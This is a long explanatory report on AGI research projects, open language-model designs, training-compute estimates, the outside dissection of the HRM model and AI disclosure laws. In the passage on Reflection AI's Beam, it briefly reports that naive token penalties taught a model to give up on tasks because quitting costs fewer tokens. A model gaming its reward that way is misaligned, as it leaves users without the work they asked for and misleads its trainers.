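Here A stands for the robots, B for battery-powered machines and C for quiet ones, s_AB is the share of A that is also B, and s_B and s_C are the shares of all machines that are B and C. If 20% of machines run on batteries and 30% are quiet, the first term gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The second term covers the robots without batteries. 17.5% of those should be quiet, which adds 0.0175 and brings the answer to about 74%. The formula assumes that the factory's battery-powered robots are as likely to be quiet as battery-powered machines in general, and that its other robots are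 as likely to be quiet as other machines. If the robots are unusually noisy, the answer is wrong, and the error can't be seen from the formula.

Other methods work on the same graph. One evolves small programs by varying the better ones, and another gives each item a level of importance that rises when the item proves useful. Goertzel's central idea, cognitive synergy, is that these methods should help each other when they get stuck. If deduction has too many facts to combine, for example, it could use the importance levels to choose among them, and the evolutionary method could supply a rule that deduction would never have reached.

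Hyperon therefore faces the same combinatorial explosion as Ndea. A thousand statements can form a million ordered pairs, and an Atomspace for human-level intelligence would need far more than a thousand statements. Whether synergy can keep the number of combinations manageable is an empirical question, and the 2023 paper mainly describes a design. The developers released an alpha version in 2024 and have since worked on faster storage and faster versions of MeTTa. There is still no well-known benchmark result for the whole system, or for the more basic claim that the methods work better together than separately. A small test of that claim could run the same reasoning problems with the importance levels switched on and off, much as VERSES did with merging. Goertzel has still given dates for AGI.

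### The Thousand Brains Project

The Thousand Brains Project gives each part of its system its own knowledge, whereas Hyperon's methods all share one store of knowledge. The project grew out of Numenta, the company Jeff Hawkins founded to study the neocortex, and it develops its software in the open. Hawkins theorizes that the neocortex consists of many copies of roughly the same circuit, the cortical column, and that each column learns its own models of whole objects.

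The project's software, Monty, copies this arrangement. A sensor module detects features on a small patch of an object, by sight or touch, and reports them with their locations. A learning module stores these reports as a map of features at locations. To recognise an object, Monty moves its sensor from place to place while each learning module builds up evidence for and against every object it has learned. Monty then outputs the object's identity and orientation. The modules exchange messages in a common format, which *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) presents as the way to combine different senses and levels of abstraction.

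One learning module can do all this alone, but several are faster because they vote. Suppose two fingers touch a mug, one on the handle and the other on the rim five centimetres away. The first module has evidence for a mug and a jug, the second for a mug and a bowl. If they exchanged only names, they could agree on "mug", but they would also agree if the handle were glued to the inside. So each module also sends the location that goes with each hypothesis, adjusted for the distance between the sensors. The first module's vote for the mug thus includes where on the rim the second finger should be, and the second module counts that vote only as far as the location fits its own. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) explains that this lets the modules take the object's structure into account and recognise it with fewer movements.

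In that paper the team tested Monty on the YCB set of household objects, such as mugs and tools. Monty recognised objects largely by their overall shape, detected symmetries without being told to, and learned new objects quickly and with little computation compared with deep learning. It could also learn objects one after another, whereas neural networks trained this way are prone to catastrophic forgetting.

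Household objects are easy in some ways, however, because they keep their shape and sit still while the sensor moves around them. The theory covers "any level of abstraction", but a map of features at locations describes a mug much more naturally than a contract or a proof. Even voting between vision and touch was still future work in 2025. The team fairly calls Monty a "simple, first-generation implementation". The main open question is whether the same module can handle ideas that have no obvious location.

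### John Carmack's Keen Technologies

Keen Technologies has published pieces of research but no full design. John Carmack, the programmer behind *Doom*, founded it with an initial round of $20 million in 2022 and partnered with Richard Sutton the following year, according to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023). In the slides for a 2025 talk, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, Carmack listed six researchers and described the company's work as "Research, not product". He also included a section on missteps, which begins with having worked at too low a level. He objects that language models "can know everything without learning anything", and wants systems that learn from experience in real time. A simulated game normally waits for the program to choose a move, but the physical world doesn't. To study this difference, Javed, Modayil and colleagues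 built a robot that works an Atari joystick, with a camera pointed at the screen (*Physical Atari*, 2026). Keen has released the platform's code so that other groups can use it to compare learning methods. Carmack writes in his slides that AGI still needs fundamental discoveries, which is a good reason for Keen not to have a full design.

### Openness and results compared

| Project | What is public | Main measured result | Largest untested step |
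|---|---|---|---|
| Ndea | Outline of the approach; a paper with one Ndea author | 91–99% or better on unfamiliar list tasks | Programs with branches and variable quantities; symbolic descent |
| VERSES (AXIOM) | Full design, code and test games | Best average in six of ten simple games | Scenes where colour doesn't identify objects |
| OpenCog Hyperon | Design and code | No well-known result for the whole system | Whether the reasoning methods help each other |
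| Thousand Brains Project | Design and code | Recognising household objects and their orientation | Abstract concepts; combining senses |
| Keen Technologies | Talks, papers and code for a robot platform | A robot that plays Atari through a camera and joystick | No full design to test |
| OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | No architecture | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Depends on the definition of AGI |

ARC-AGI-3 is the version of Chollet's benchmark closest to what AXIOM does. It consists of unfamiliar interactive games without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports both of Astra's scores. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back, and the higher from a harness that preserves Astra's reasoning between requests.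 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human.

OpenAI's system, whose architecture outsiders can't inspect, does very well on the kind of task that Chollet designed to expose the limits of large models, while the open designs have shown results only on much simpler problems. This doesn't show that secrecy helps, because OpenAI has vastly more computing power than any of these projects. A company with a leading product also has more to lose by publishing, while a small project has good reasons to publish because it needs other people to try its ideas.

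The comparison is also unfair to AXIOM in one respect, because ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in the game but not the data it saw beforehand. Astra had an enormous training run before the test, while AXIOM started each of its games with only what its designers had built in. If the aim is to learn the most from the least experience, AXIOM may well be the more interesting system.

To predict when AGI will arrive, though, one would need to know how quickly each method's resource needs grow as problems get harder, not only how efficient it is on easy ones. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss by fitting a curve to results from smaller models, and METR plots the length of tasks that language models can complete. None of these smaller projects has an equivalent. VERSES could start one by running AXIOM on games of gradually increasing visual complexity and reporting how many clusters and steps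 each game needs. If those numbers grew slowly, the case for small, structured models would be much stronger.

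## What outsiders can calculate and test once an architecture is published

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, and Thinking Machines and Reflection AI in the United States, publish the designs of their large language models. These models are far more capable than AXIOM or Monty, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Outsiders can use a published design to calculate how much computation a model took to train, and sometimes to find out whether the model works for the reason its makers give.

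### Four open language models

All four models are mixture-of-experts transformers that accept about a million tokens at once. Ordinary attention needs a great deal of computation at that length because it compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Much of what is new in these designs is meant to avoid that computation.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes its larger model, V4-Pro, down to individual settings. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Most of its 61 layers alternate between two forms of attention. Compressed Sparse Attention merges every four tokens into one entry, then picks the 1,024 entries most relevant to the current token. Heavily Compressed Attention merges every 128 tokens and uses all the resulting entries. With a million tokens of text, the model uses 1,024 of 250,000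 entries in one layer and all of about 7,800 in the next. DeepSeek estimates that at this length V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for the stored text.

DeepSeek also changed how layers pass on information. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers, and V4-Pro keeps four such lists and mixes them between layers. Unrestricted mixing made training unstable. If each of the 61 layers enlarged the numbers by 10%, they would be more than 300 times larger by the end. DeepSeek therefore requires the mixing weights to be non-negative, with every row and column adding up to 1. For example, with two lists and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the numbers 10 and 2 become 7.6 and 4.4, which still add up to 12.

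The report also gives much of the training recipe, including learning rates and the stages in which DeepSeek lengthened the training texts. It describes two tricks that stopped sudden jumps in the loss and says that nobody fully understands why they work. It describes the data only by category. Because the weights are released and outside benchmarks are available, DeepSeek reaches every level of disclosure up to outside-tested results. Its founder has named AGI as the goal, but the company has published no plan for getting there. The report calls efficient handling of long texts a foundation for "future paradigms like online learning" and estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trails the best closed models by three to six months. That estimate compares DeepSeek with its competitors and doesn't show how close any of them is to AGI.

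Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the largest of the four, with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. The company released the weights in July 2026 with a detailed technical report and some of its training infrastructure, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Most of its layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a growing list of earlier tokens, so the computation these layers need for each new token doesn't increase with the length of the text. Because the summary loses detail, about a quarter of the layers still have access to the whole text.

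K3 was close to the best closed models at release. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that it was second only to Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work. Moonshot, whose founder also talks of AGI, reaches the same levels as DeepSeek and has no published plan either.

Other researchers soon used the design. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) had predicted that leading models would keep some layers with access to the whole text, but fewer than half. When Moonshot released K3, its configuration file showed 24 such layers out of 93, or 26%. A model with none would have refuted the prediction, but the test was fairly easy to pass because any share between zero and a half counted and an earlier Kimi model already had the same proportion. Outsiders cannot run even this easy test on GPT-6 Astra. Academics have also started to modify the design.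 For example, *Complex KDA* (2026) studies and extends what Kimi Delta Attention can express.

Thinking Machines has disclosed less about Inkling. The architecture is public, and Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, notes two unusual features. Every layer contains a short convolution, which blends each token with its close neighbours, and the model learns how much the distance between two tokens should matter instead of following the usual fixed rule. The company has disclosed much less about the recipe. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card shorter than he expects from an American lab and almost nothing of interest in the document on training data. Inkling therefore reaches the architecture, weights and outside-testing levels of disclosure, but mostly not the recipe level. Thinking Machines says it wants AI that people can understand and customise, and has not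 published a plan for AGI.

Thinking Machines also released Inkling-Small, a smaller model with the same architecture as Inkling, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*. Outsiders can compare the two models to see what changes with size, although two data points are too few to fit a curve.

Reflection AI released Beam's weights in October 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) followed in November. Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, in 52 layers. Five out of every six layers attend only to the last 512 tokens, and the sixth attends to the whole context. The report also describes how Beam was trained, from filtering web pages to reinforcement learning, in which it made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Reflection penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told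 Marshall (*Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, 2026) that doing this naively teaches a model not to solve the task, since giving up takes fewer tokens than working. His remedy was a very large amount of reinforcement learning.

Reflection AI reaches all six levels because it also states a goal and a research thesis. It wants to build superintelligence and believes "reinforcement learning at scale will unlock the next frontier of capability". This is the closest any of the four comes to a plan, because results could count against the thesis, for example if scores stopped rising as the company added computation. Scores were still rising when Beam's run ended. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that browsing scores rose even during a training phase with no browsing tasks. But Reflection hasn't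 said which abilities it expects reinforcement learning to produce, or how much computation they would take.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 | Inkling | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 975 billion | 501 billion |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 104 billion | 41 billion | 23.4 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 | 66 | 52 |
| Training recipe | Detailed | Detailed report, some code | Brief | Detailed |
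| Plan for AGI | None | None | None | None |

### Calculating the training computation

Two of the published numbers are enough to estimate how much computation pre-training took. Researchers count this in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. The usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting what happens to each parameter for each token. When the network makes its prediction, it multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a total, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the network takes about twice as much again, because the algorithm calculates both how the error depends on the parameter and how it depends on the numbers coming from the layer below. That adds 4. Inactive experts take no part in either step, which is why only active parameters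 count.

Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The same formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was trained on 33 trillion tokens, and 1.1 × 10²⁵ for Inkling, which was trained on 45 trillion, including some from images, audio and video. Training Kimi K3 would take about 6.2 × 10²³ per trillion tokens.

These totals are a poor guide to which model is better. Beam took less than a third of Inkling's computation but scores higher on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several benchmarks. FutureSearch reports scores of 30 for Beam and about 25 for Inkling. Neither is close to the top, and Beam was tenth among open-weight models when FutureSearch assessed Reflection.

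Part of the reason is that the formula leaves out reinforcement learning. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips in under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks. The second stage therefore took at least 1.7 times as much chip time. That chip time is hard to convert into FLOP, because chips do less arithmetic per second while a model is generating text than while it is training, and they may also have to wait for a task's software to run. Leaving out reinforcement learning hardly mattered when pre-training took nearly all the computation, as it did for GPT-3.

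### Estimating a model whose maker gives no numbers

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or the number of tokens it was trained on, so the formula is no use there. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, can approach the problem from the hardware instead:

C ≈ chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is usually well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. For GPT-4, Epoch relied on unofficial reports that OpenAI had used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their peak speed. An A100 can do 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and 95 days is 8.2 million seconds, so

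C ≈ 25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 8.2 million × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

OpenAI has never confirmed any of the three reported figures. If all three were off by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, an estimate calculated from them would be off by a factor of 3.4. Epoch expects its "confident" estimates to be within a factor of about three of the truth, and its "likely" estimates within a factor of about ten.

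Outsiders can test the hardware method on Beam because Reflection gives figures for both calculations. It reports 21% utilisation in steady running. Nvidia rates a GB300 at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training. At that utilisation, 6,144 chips would do about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP over a full four weeks, more than twice the 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculated from the parameters and tokens.

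At that speed the chips would have finished the job in 12 days. "Under four weeks" may mean much less than four weeks, or the chips may have spent much of the time running more slowly, or in smaller numbers, than the headline figures suggest. (If the 21% refers to the chips' faster 8-bit arithmetic, the gap is twice as large.) Either way, an estimate based only on the hardware figures would have been off by a factor of two or more, even though those figures came from the company itself and Epoch usually has to work with worse ones.

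Errors of this size are tolerable in forecasting. Epoch found in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, an error of a factor of three shifts a forecast by about nine months, and a factor of ten by about eighteen. A forecast that assumes AGI will take a certain amount of computation has much larger uncertainties, including how much computation AGI will take.

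A more serious problem is that outsiders cannot tell from hardware how well a company uses its computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took less than half the training computation that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, and it is a far better model. To project progress, outsiders would want to know how fast training recipes are improving. The Beam report shows how a company can measure this.

Reflection trained a series of small models of increasing size and fitted the same kind of curve that OpenAI had used for GPT-4. It then tested each proposed change to the architecture or data on models of several sizes and used the curve to estimate how much computation the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. If a changed model reaches a certain loss with 10²¹ FLOP and the old recipe would have needed 1.2 × 10²¹, the change has a compute efficiency of 1.2. Reflection ignored differences of less than 5%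 because chance could produce them.

Moonshot has published a figure of roughly this kind for a whole generation of models, claiming that K3's recipe is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Outsiders cannot easily check that number, and Moonshot has an interest in reporting a high one. Still, OpenAI or Anthropic could publish a similar figure every year without revealing any of its architecture, and that figure would help forecasters more than an architecture diagram would.

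### Taking the Hierarchical Reasoning Model apart

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore start-up that says it is working towards AGI, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The model had 27 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the number Beam uses for each token. Sapient reported that HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of Chollet's visual puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a much larger reasoning model.

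The company credited a structure inspired by the brain. HRM has two small transformer modules that work at different speeds. The fast module updates its state several times to work on details, then the slow module updates once using the fast module's result, and the cycle repeats. After a few cycles, the model produces an answer. An outer loop can then feed the model's internal state into another round to improve the answer.

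If the two-speed structure explained the score, a better architecture could replace most of the computing power that leading companies are buying, and forecasts based on computing power would greatly underestimate progress. Sapient released its code, so the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, could test that explanation. The foundation published its analysis that August.

HRM scored 32% on puzzles that the foundation keeps private, which is lower than Sapient's own result but still remarkable for such a small model. It scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark. The foundation then changed the system's parts one by one.

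An ordinary transformer of the same size, substituted for HRM's two hierarchical modules, came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's score, even though nobody had tuned the settings for it. The outer refinement loop, which Sapient's paper covered in much less detail, mattered far more. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points compared with none, and further rounds raised it again.

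Sapient had trained HRM on the worked examples from the test puzzles and from many other puzzles, but not on the answers to the test questions. When the foundation left the other puzzles out of the training data, HRM still scored 31% on the public set, compared with 41% before. So most of its score came from training on examples from the same puzzles it was tested on. This is a legitimate method, close to the test-time training that Akyürek's team had used a year earlier, but it gives little reason to think that HRM had learned to reason in general.

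*Less is More*, an October 2025 paper by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which keeps the repeated refinement but drops the hierarchy. The model has a single network with two layers and 7 million parameters, and it stores a current answer and a scratchpad. The network updates the scratchpad six times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats this process for up to 16 rounds of refinement.

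| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 million | 7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1, as reported by the developer | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-1, tested by ARC Prize | 32% | 40% |
| ARC-AGI-2, tested by ARC Prize | 2% | 6% |
| Very hard sudoku, reported in *Less is More* | 55% | 87% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau also tried putting the second network back, and TRM's sudoku score fell from 87% to 82%. On that test, the separation into two networks that Sapient had thought important made the model somewhat worse.

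TRM also has a serious limit, which is that it relies on a learned label for each puzzle. When Antonio Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the label with a blank in late 2025, the model solved no puzzles. It therefore cannot solve a puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples.

Within about four months of Sapient's paper, outsiders had confirmed that a tiny model could do surprisingly well on ARC, rejected most of the paper's explanation for it, and built a smaller model that did better. If Sapient had published only the diagram and the score, readers might still believe that the hierarchy produced the result.

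HRM's small size made it unusually easy for outsiders to test which of its parts mattered. Repeating Beam's pre-training with one component removed would take about 2.3 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed, which would cost nearly $5 million at $2 an hour. Very few universities could pay for even one such experiment. Outsiders can study the finished weights of models this size, but to learn which parts mattered, they mostly have to rely on the company's own tests on smaller models.

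### Magic and Integral AI

Magic, an American start-up that also says it is working towards AGI, announced a model called LTM-2-mini in August 2024, along with $320 million of new funding. It said the model could take in 100 million tokens, the equivalent of about 750 novels. Magic claimed that, for a text of that length, its method needed roughly a thousandth of the computation per token that attention needed in Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time. Llama would need 638 H100 chips just to store the text for one user, while LTM-2-mini needed a fraction of one.

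Magic published a test called HashHop, with code, but did not publish its model's architecture or weights or give the public a way to use the model. In the test, a model reads a huge list of pairs of random strings, such as "QX7 leads to 4TP" and "4TP leads to M2C", and must identify where a chain starting at QX7 ends. Random strings give no hints, so the model must have kept the whole list. The test is well designed, and outsiders could run it on other models, but not on the Magic model it was meant to demonstrate.

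Magic had not released LTM-2-mini by the end of 2025 and appears not to have released it since. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Thinking Machines and Reflection offer a hundredth of the context length that Magic claimed. Outsiders can't tell from this whether Magic's method never worked, works on random strings but poorly on real software, or works well but costs too much to turn into a product.

In December 2025, Integral AI, a Tokyo company led by the former Google researcher Jad Tarifi, announced what it called the world's first "AGI-capable" model. The company defines AGI as a system that learns new skills without existing data or human help, does so safely and reliably, and uses no more energy than a person would need to learn the same skill. It said that robots in its trials had learned new tasks without supervision, and it compared the system's layered structure to the human neocortex. It did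 not release weights or independent test results with the announcement, and no outside confirmation seems to have followed.

Integral AI's energy condition would be easy to check without knowing anything about the architecture. A person's body uses about 100 watts, so LeCun's example of a teenager learning to drive in 20 hours takes about 2 kilowatt-hours. One H100 running at full power uses that much in three hours. Integral AI could let an outside laboratory choose a skill the system has never seen, watch it learn, and measure the electricity it uses.

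Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic regularly go through tests of this sort. Outsiders can sometimes also learn which parts of the surrounding software matter. For example, the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that preserving its reasoning between requests helps a great deal. ARC Prize could make that comparison because the software that preserves the reasoning is outside the model. ARC Prize was able to find out which parts of HRM produced its score, but it would need OpenAI's help to do the same for Astra.

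## How transparency is measured, and what companies must tell regulators and investors

ARC Prize could examine HRM's components because Sapient had chosen to publish its code. Most of what outsiders know about AI companies still depends on what the companies choose to publish, although a few laws now require some disclosure, and companies that sell shares to the public must disclose more. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much the companies make public.

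### What the index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about the company and its flagship foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many uses. A company gets one point for each question that its disclosures answer adequately. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as the largest sources of licensed data and the water used in the final training run. Thirty cover the model itself, including its architecture and how the company tested it. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company handles misuse.

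The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks each company to fill in a report, scores it, and discusses the result with the company. In 2025 it contacted 23 companies, and only seven sent a report. For six others, researchers gathered the information with help from an AI agent and checked everything it found by hand.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
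| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 |

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

### Why the average fell

The 2025 edition changed the questions, so the 17-point fall does not by itself show a collapse in openness. It added questions about how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them after release, and it made several old questions harder. In the first two editions, a company could earn separate points for stating its model's input type, output type, components, size and architecture. Now it must state all five to earn a single point, so a company that says its model reads text and images but keeps the size secret earns nothing.

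The set of companies scored also changed. Five of those scored in 2024 dropped out, including the top scorer. The four newcomers, DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14), averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to about 49, a drop almost two-thirds smaller than the one across all companies scored.

That average combines large gains and losses. IBM's score rose by 31 points, and that of Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose by 16. The other seven companies' scores fell by about 15 points on average, with Mistral down 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

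Less cooperation might explain some of the drop in scores. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies contacted agreed to send a report in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025. Companies could use their 2024 reports to disclose new information, and on average they did so for about 17 of the 100 questions. But Meta's and OpenAI's scores fell a long way even though both companies sent reports in 2025, and Anthropic lost only 5 points despite sending none.

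Some companies have also clearly stopped publishing information they used to disclose. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions of its training run in 2024, but none of these in 2025. So transparency among the large developers probably did decline, but by considerably less than 17 points.

### How much architecture counts

Architecture counts for very little in the index. One question covers the five basic properties and another covers a detailed description of the architecture, so a company that published its full design would gain at most two points for it. Both belong to a group of four questions called model information. The other two cover which models the company built its model from, and how much time and computation the model needs to do a specified task. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on all four.

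Anthropic has never published the size of a Claude model it sells, but it is not on that list, presumably because it earned credit on one of the other two questions. Mistral is on the list despite releasing the weights of many models, because the index covers only each company's flagship model.

The five companies with open weights score about 50 out of 100 on average, and the eight closed companies about 35. IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 81, account for the whole gap. The other three open-weight companies, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average only 30, less than the closed companies. DeepSeek publishes its architectures in great detail but loses points in other areas, such as its data and what happens after release. Its overall score of 32 therefore makes it look more secretive about its technical work than it is.

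The type of customer seems to matter more than open weights. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which can refuse to sign a contract until they get answers. Google, Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little reason to aim for a high one.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests used to evaluate its model. If the test questions were in the training data, the model's score may partly reflect memorization, even when outsiders run the test, and they cannot tell how much. Tests that developers cannot have trained on, like the puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private, avoid most of this problem.

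The index also barely covers companies' future plans. Its only question about them is whether the company has published a roadmap of upcoming models, features or products, and a list of next year's products would presumably be enough. SSI has not released a model, so there is nothing to score. LeCun's paper, with its long list of unsolved problems, would not earn AMI Labs a point either until the company released something.

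### Counting the companies that are trying

The index covers 13 companies, and nobody knows how many others are trying to build AGI. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute made the first serious attempt at a count in 2017, in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. He used openly published material to record seven things about each project, including its size, its goals, its military connections and whether it had released source code. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most were in companies or universities, and most had published code. The largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European research programme.

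McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries. The number of projects may have grown, or the second search may have been better. Neither survey could find a project that had published nothing, so both probably overstate how open the field was.

The Economist's count of 29 neolabs is narrower, covering only companies founded within a two-year period. Singh, who relays the figures, says these companies had raised a combined $23 billion and that fewer than 35% had a commercial offering. Slightly more than half had published code, a share similar to Baum's result, but their code was often a research demonstration, whereas a project like OpenCog publishes the system it is building.

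Other counts are very different. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal put the number of neolabs "in the dozens", in an article Mint published as *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. The investment firm Leonis Capital counts 119 since 2024, with $94.3 billion in funding, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Leonis includes companies working on robots and on AI for science, many of which are not trying to build AGI. Average funding per company is about $790 million in both Leonis's count and The Economist's, but this is a poor guide to a typical neolab's funding because SSI alone accounts for about $8 billion.

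John Ioannidis and colleagues studied a wider group, the 317 private AI companies worth at least $1 billion. More than half had no scientific output that met the study's criteria, according to Empirical Health's *20+ YC startups have recently published machine learning research*. Most of these companies sell products built with AI and have no stated interest in AGI, so this is weak evidence about the neolabs. It does suggest that publishing nothing is normal for a valuable AI company and is little evidence that the company has something to hide.

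### What the European Union can ask for

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator access to much of what the index finds missing. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, on request. The documentation has to include:

- the architecture and the number of parameters;
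- the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- where the training data came from, how much there was and how the company selected it;
- the computation, time and energy that training took.

If the AI Office asks how many parameters GPT-6 Astra has, OpenAI must answer, and the Office must keep the answer confidential if it is a trade secret. Other companies that build products on a model are entitled to a shorter set of documents, which should also cover architecture and size, subject to trade secret protection. The public gets a summary of the training content, like the one OpenAI published for Astra.

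The Act exempts a company from preparing this documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimates based on parameters and tokens put Inkling just above that threshold and DeepSeek-V4-Pro just below it, before adding reinforcement learning. A company must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, so the regulator learns that training used more than this amount of computation even if it never requests the full documentation.

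Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

Most of the leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which gives them a way to show that they comply. Under the code, signatories with the most capable models must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range or a probability distribution. The estimate is a forecast of capability with a date attached, and the company must justify it to a regulator, though a risk tier in, say, cybersecurity is far short of AGI. The public may see only a summary of the forecast.

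The Act's documentation describes models that a company has already put on the market. The AI Office would learn why OpenAI chose Astra's design, but not which problems OpenAI thinks it must still solve to reach its goal. SSI and Ineffable Intelligence have put no model on the European market, so for now they have nothing to document.

### California and New York

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. Since January 2026 it has applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises those assessments and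 the role of outside evaluators in them.

SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose the architecture, the parameter count or the exact amount of computation. A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the complete version for five years.

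The state's Office of Emergency Services gets some information the public doesn't. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Internal use matters for judging how close a company is to its goal, because companies may use their best models for months before releasing them, and a model could speed up AI research without ever going on sale. But the summaries cover risk, so a company could write one without saying how much faster its research had become.

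New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, so it too applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish a safety framework. They have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

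SSI sells nothing, so it presumably falls below the revenue threshold in both states, no matter how much computing power Nvidia supplies. Revenue is a poor guide to the danger posed by a company that says it plans to earn none until it has built superintelligence, though the threshold makes sense as a way to spare small companies paperwork.

None of these laws requires companies to disclose how the perplexity of their pre-training has improved over time, the measure that might help forecasters most. According to thezvi, OpenAI published this measure in November 2026, urged other companies to do the same, and proposed it as a way to pace AI development. As of early December, any such disclosure was voluntary.

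### What private investors see

Private investors can see whatever a company is willing to show them, as Nvidia did when it looked at SSI's research. How much they see depends on how badly the company needs them, and at the moment many neolabs can choose their investors.

Ben Spector, a doctoral student at Stanford, approached investors in 2025 with a novel idea for training models but no traditional pitch deck, product idea or near-term plan to make money. His company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in January 2026 at a $1.5 billion valuation, according to Mint. The investors may well have heard the idea in detail, but the public can't tell from the valuation how good it was.

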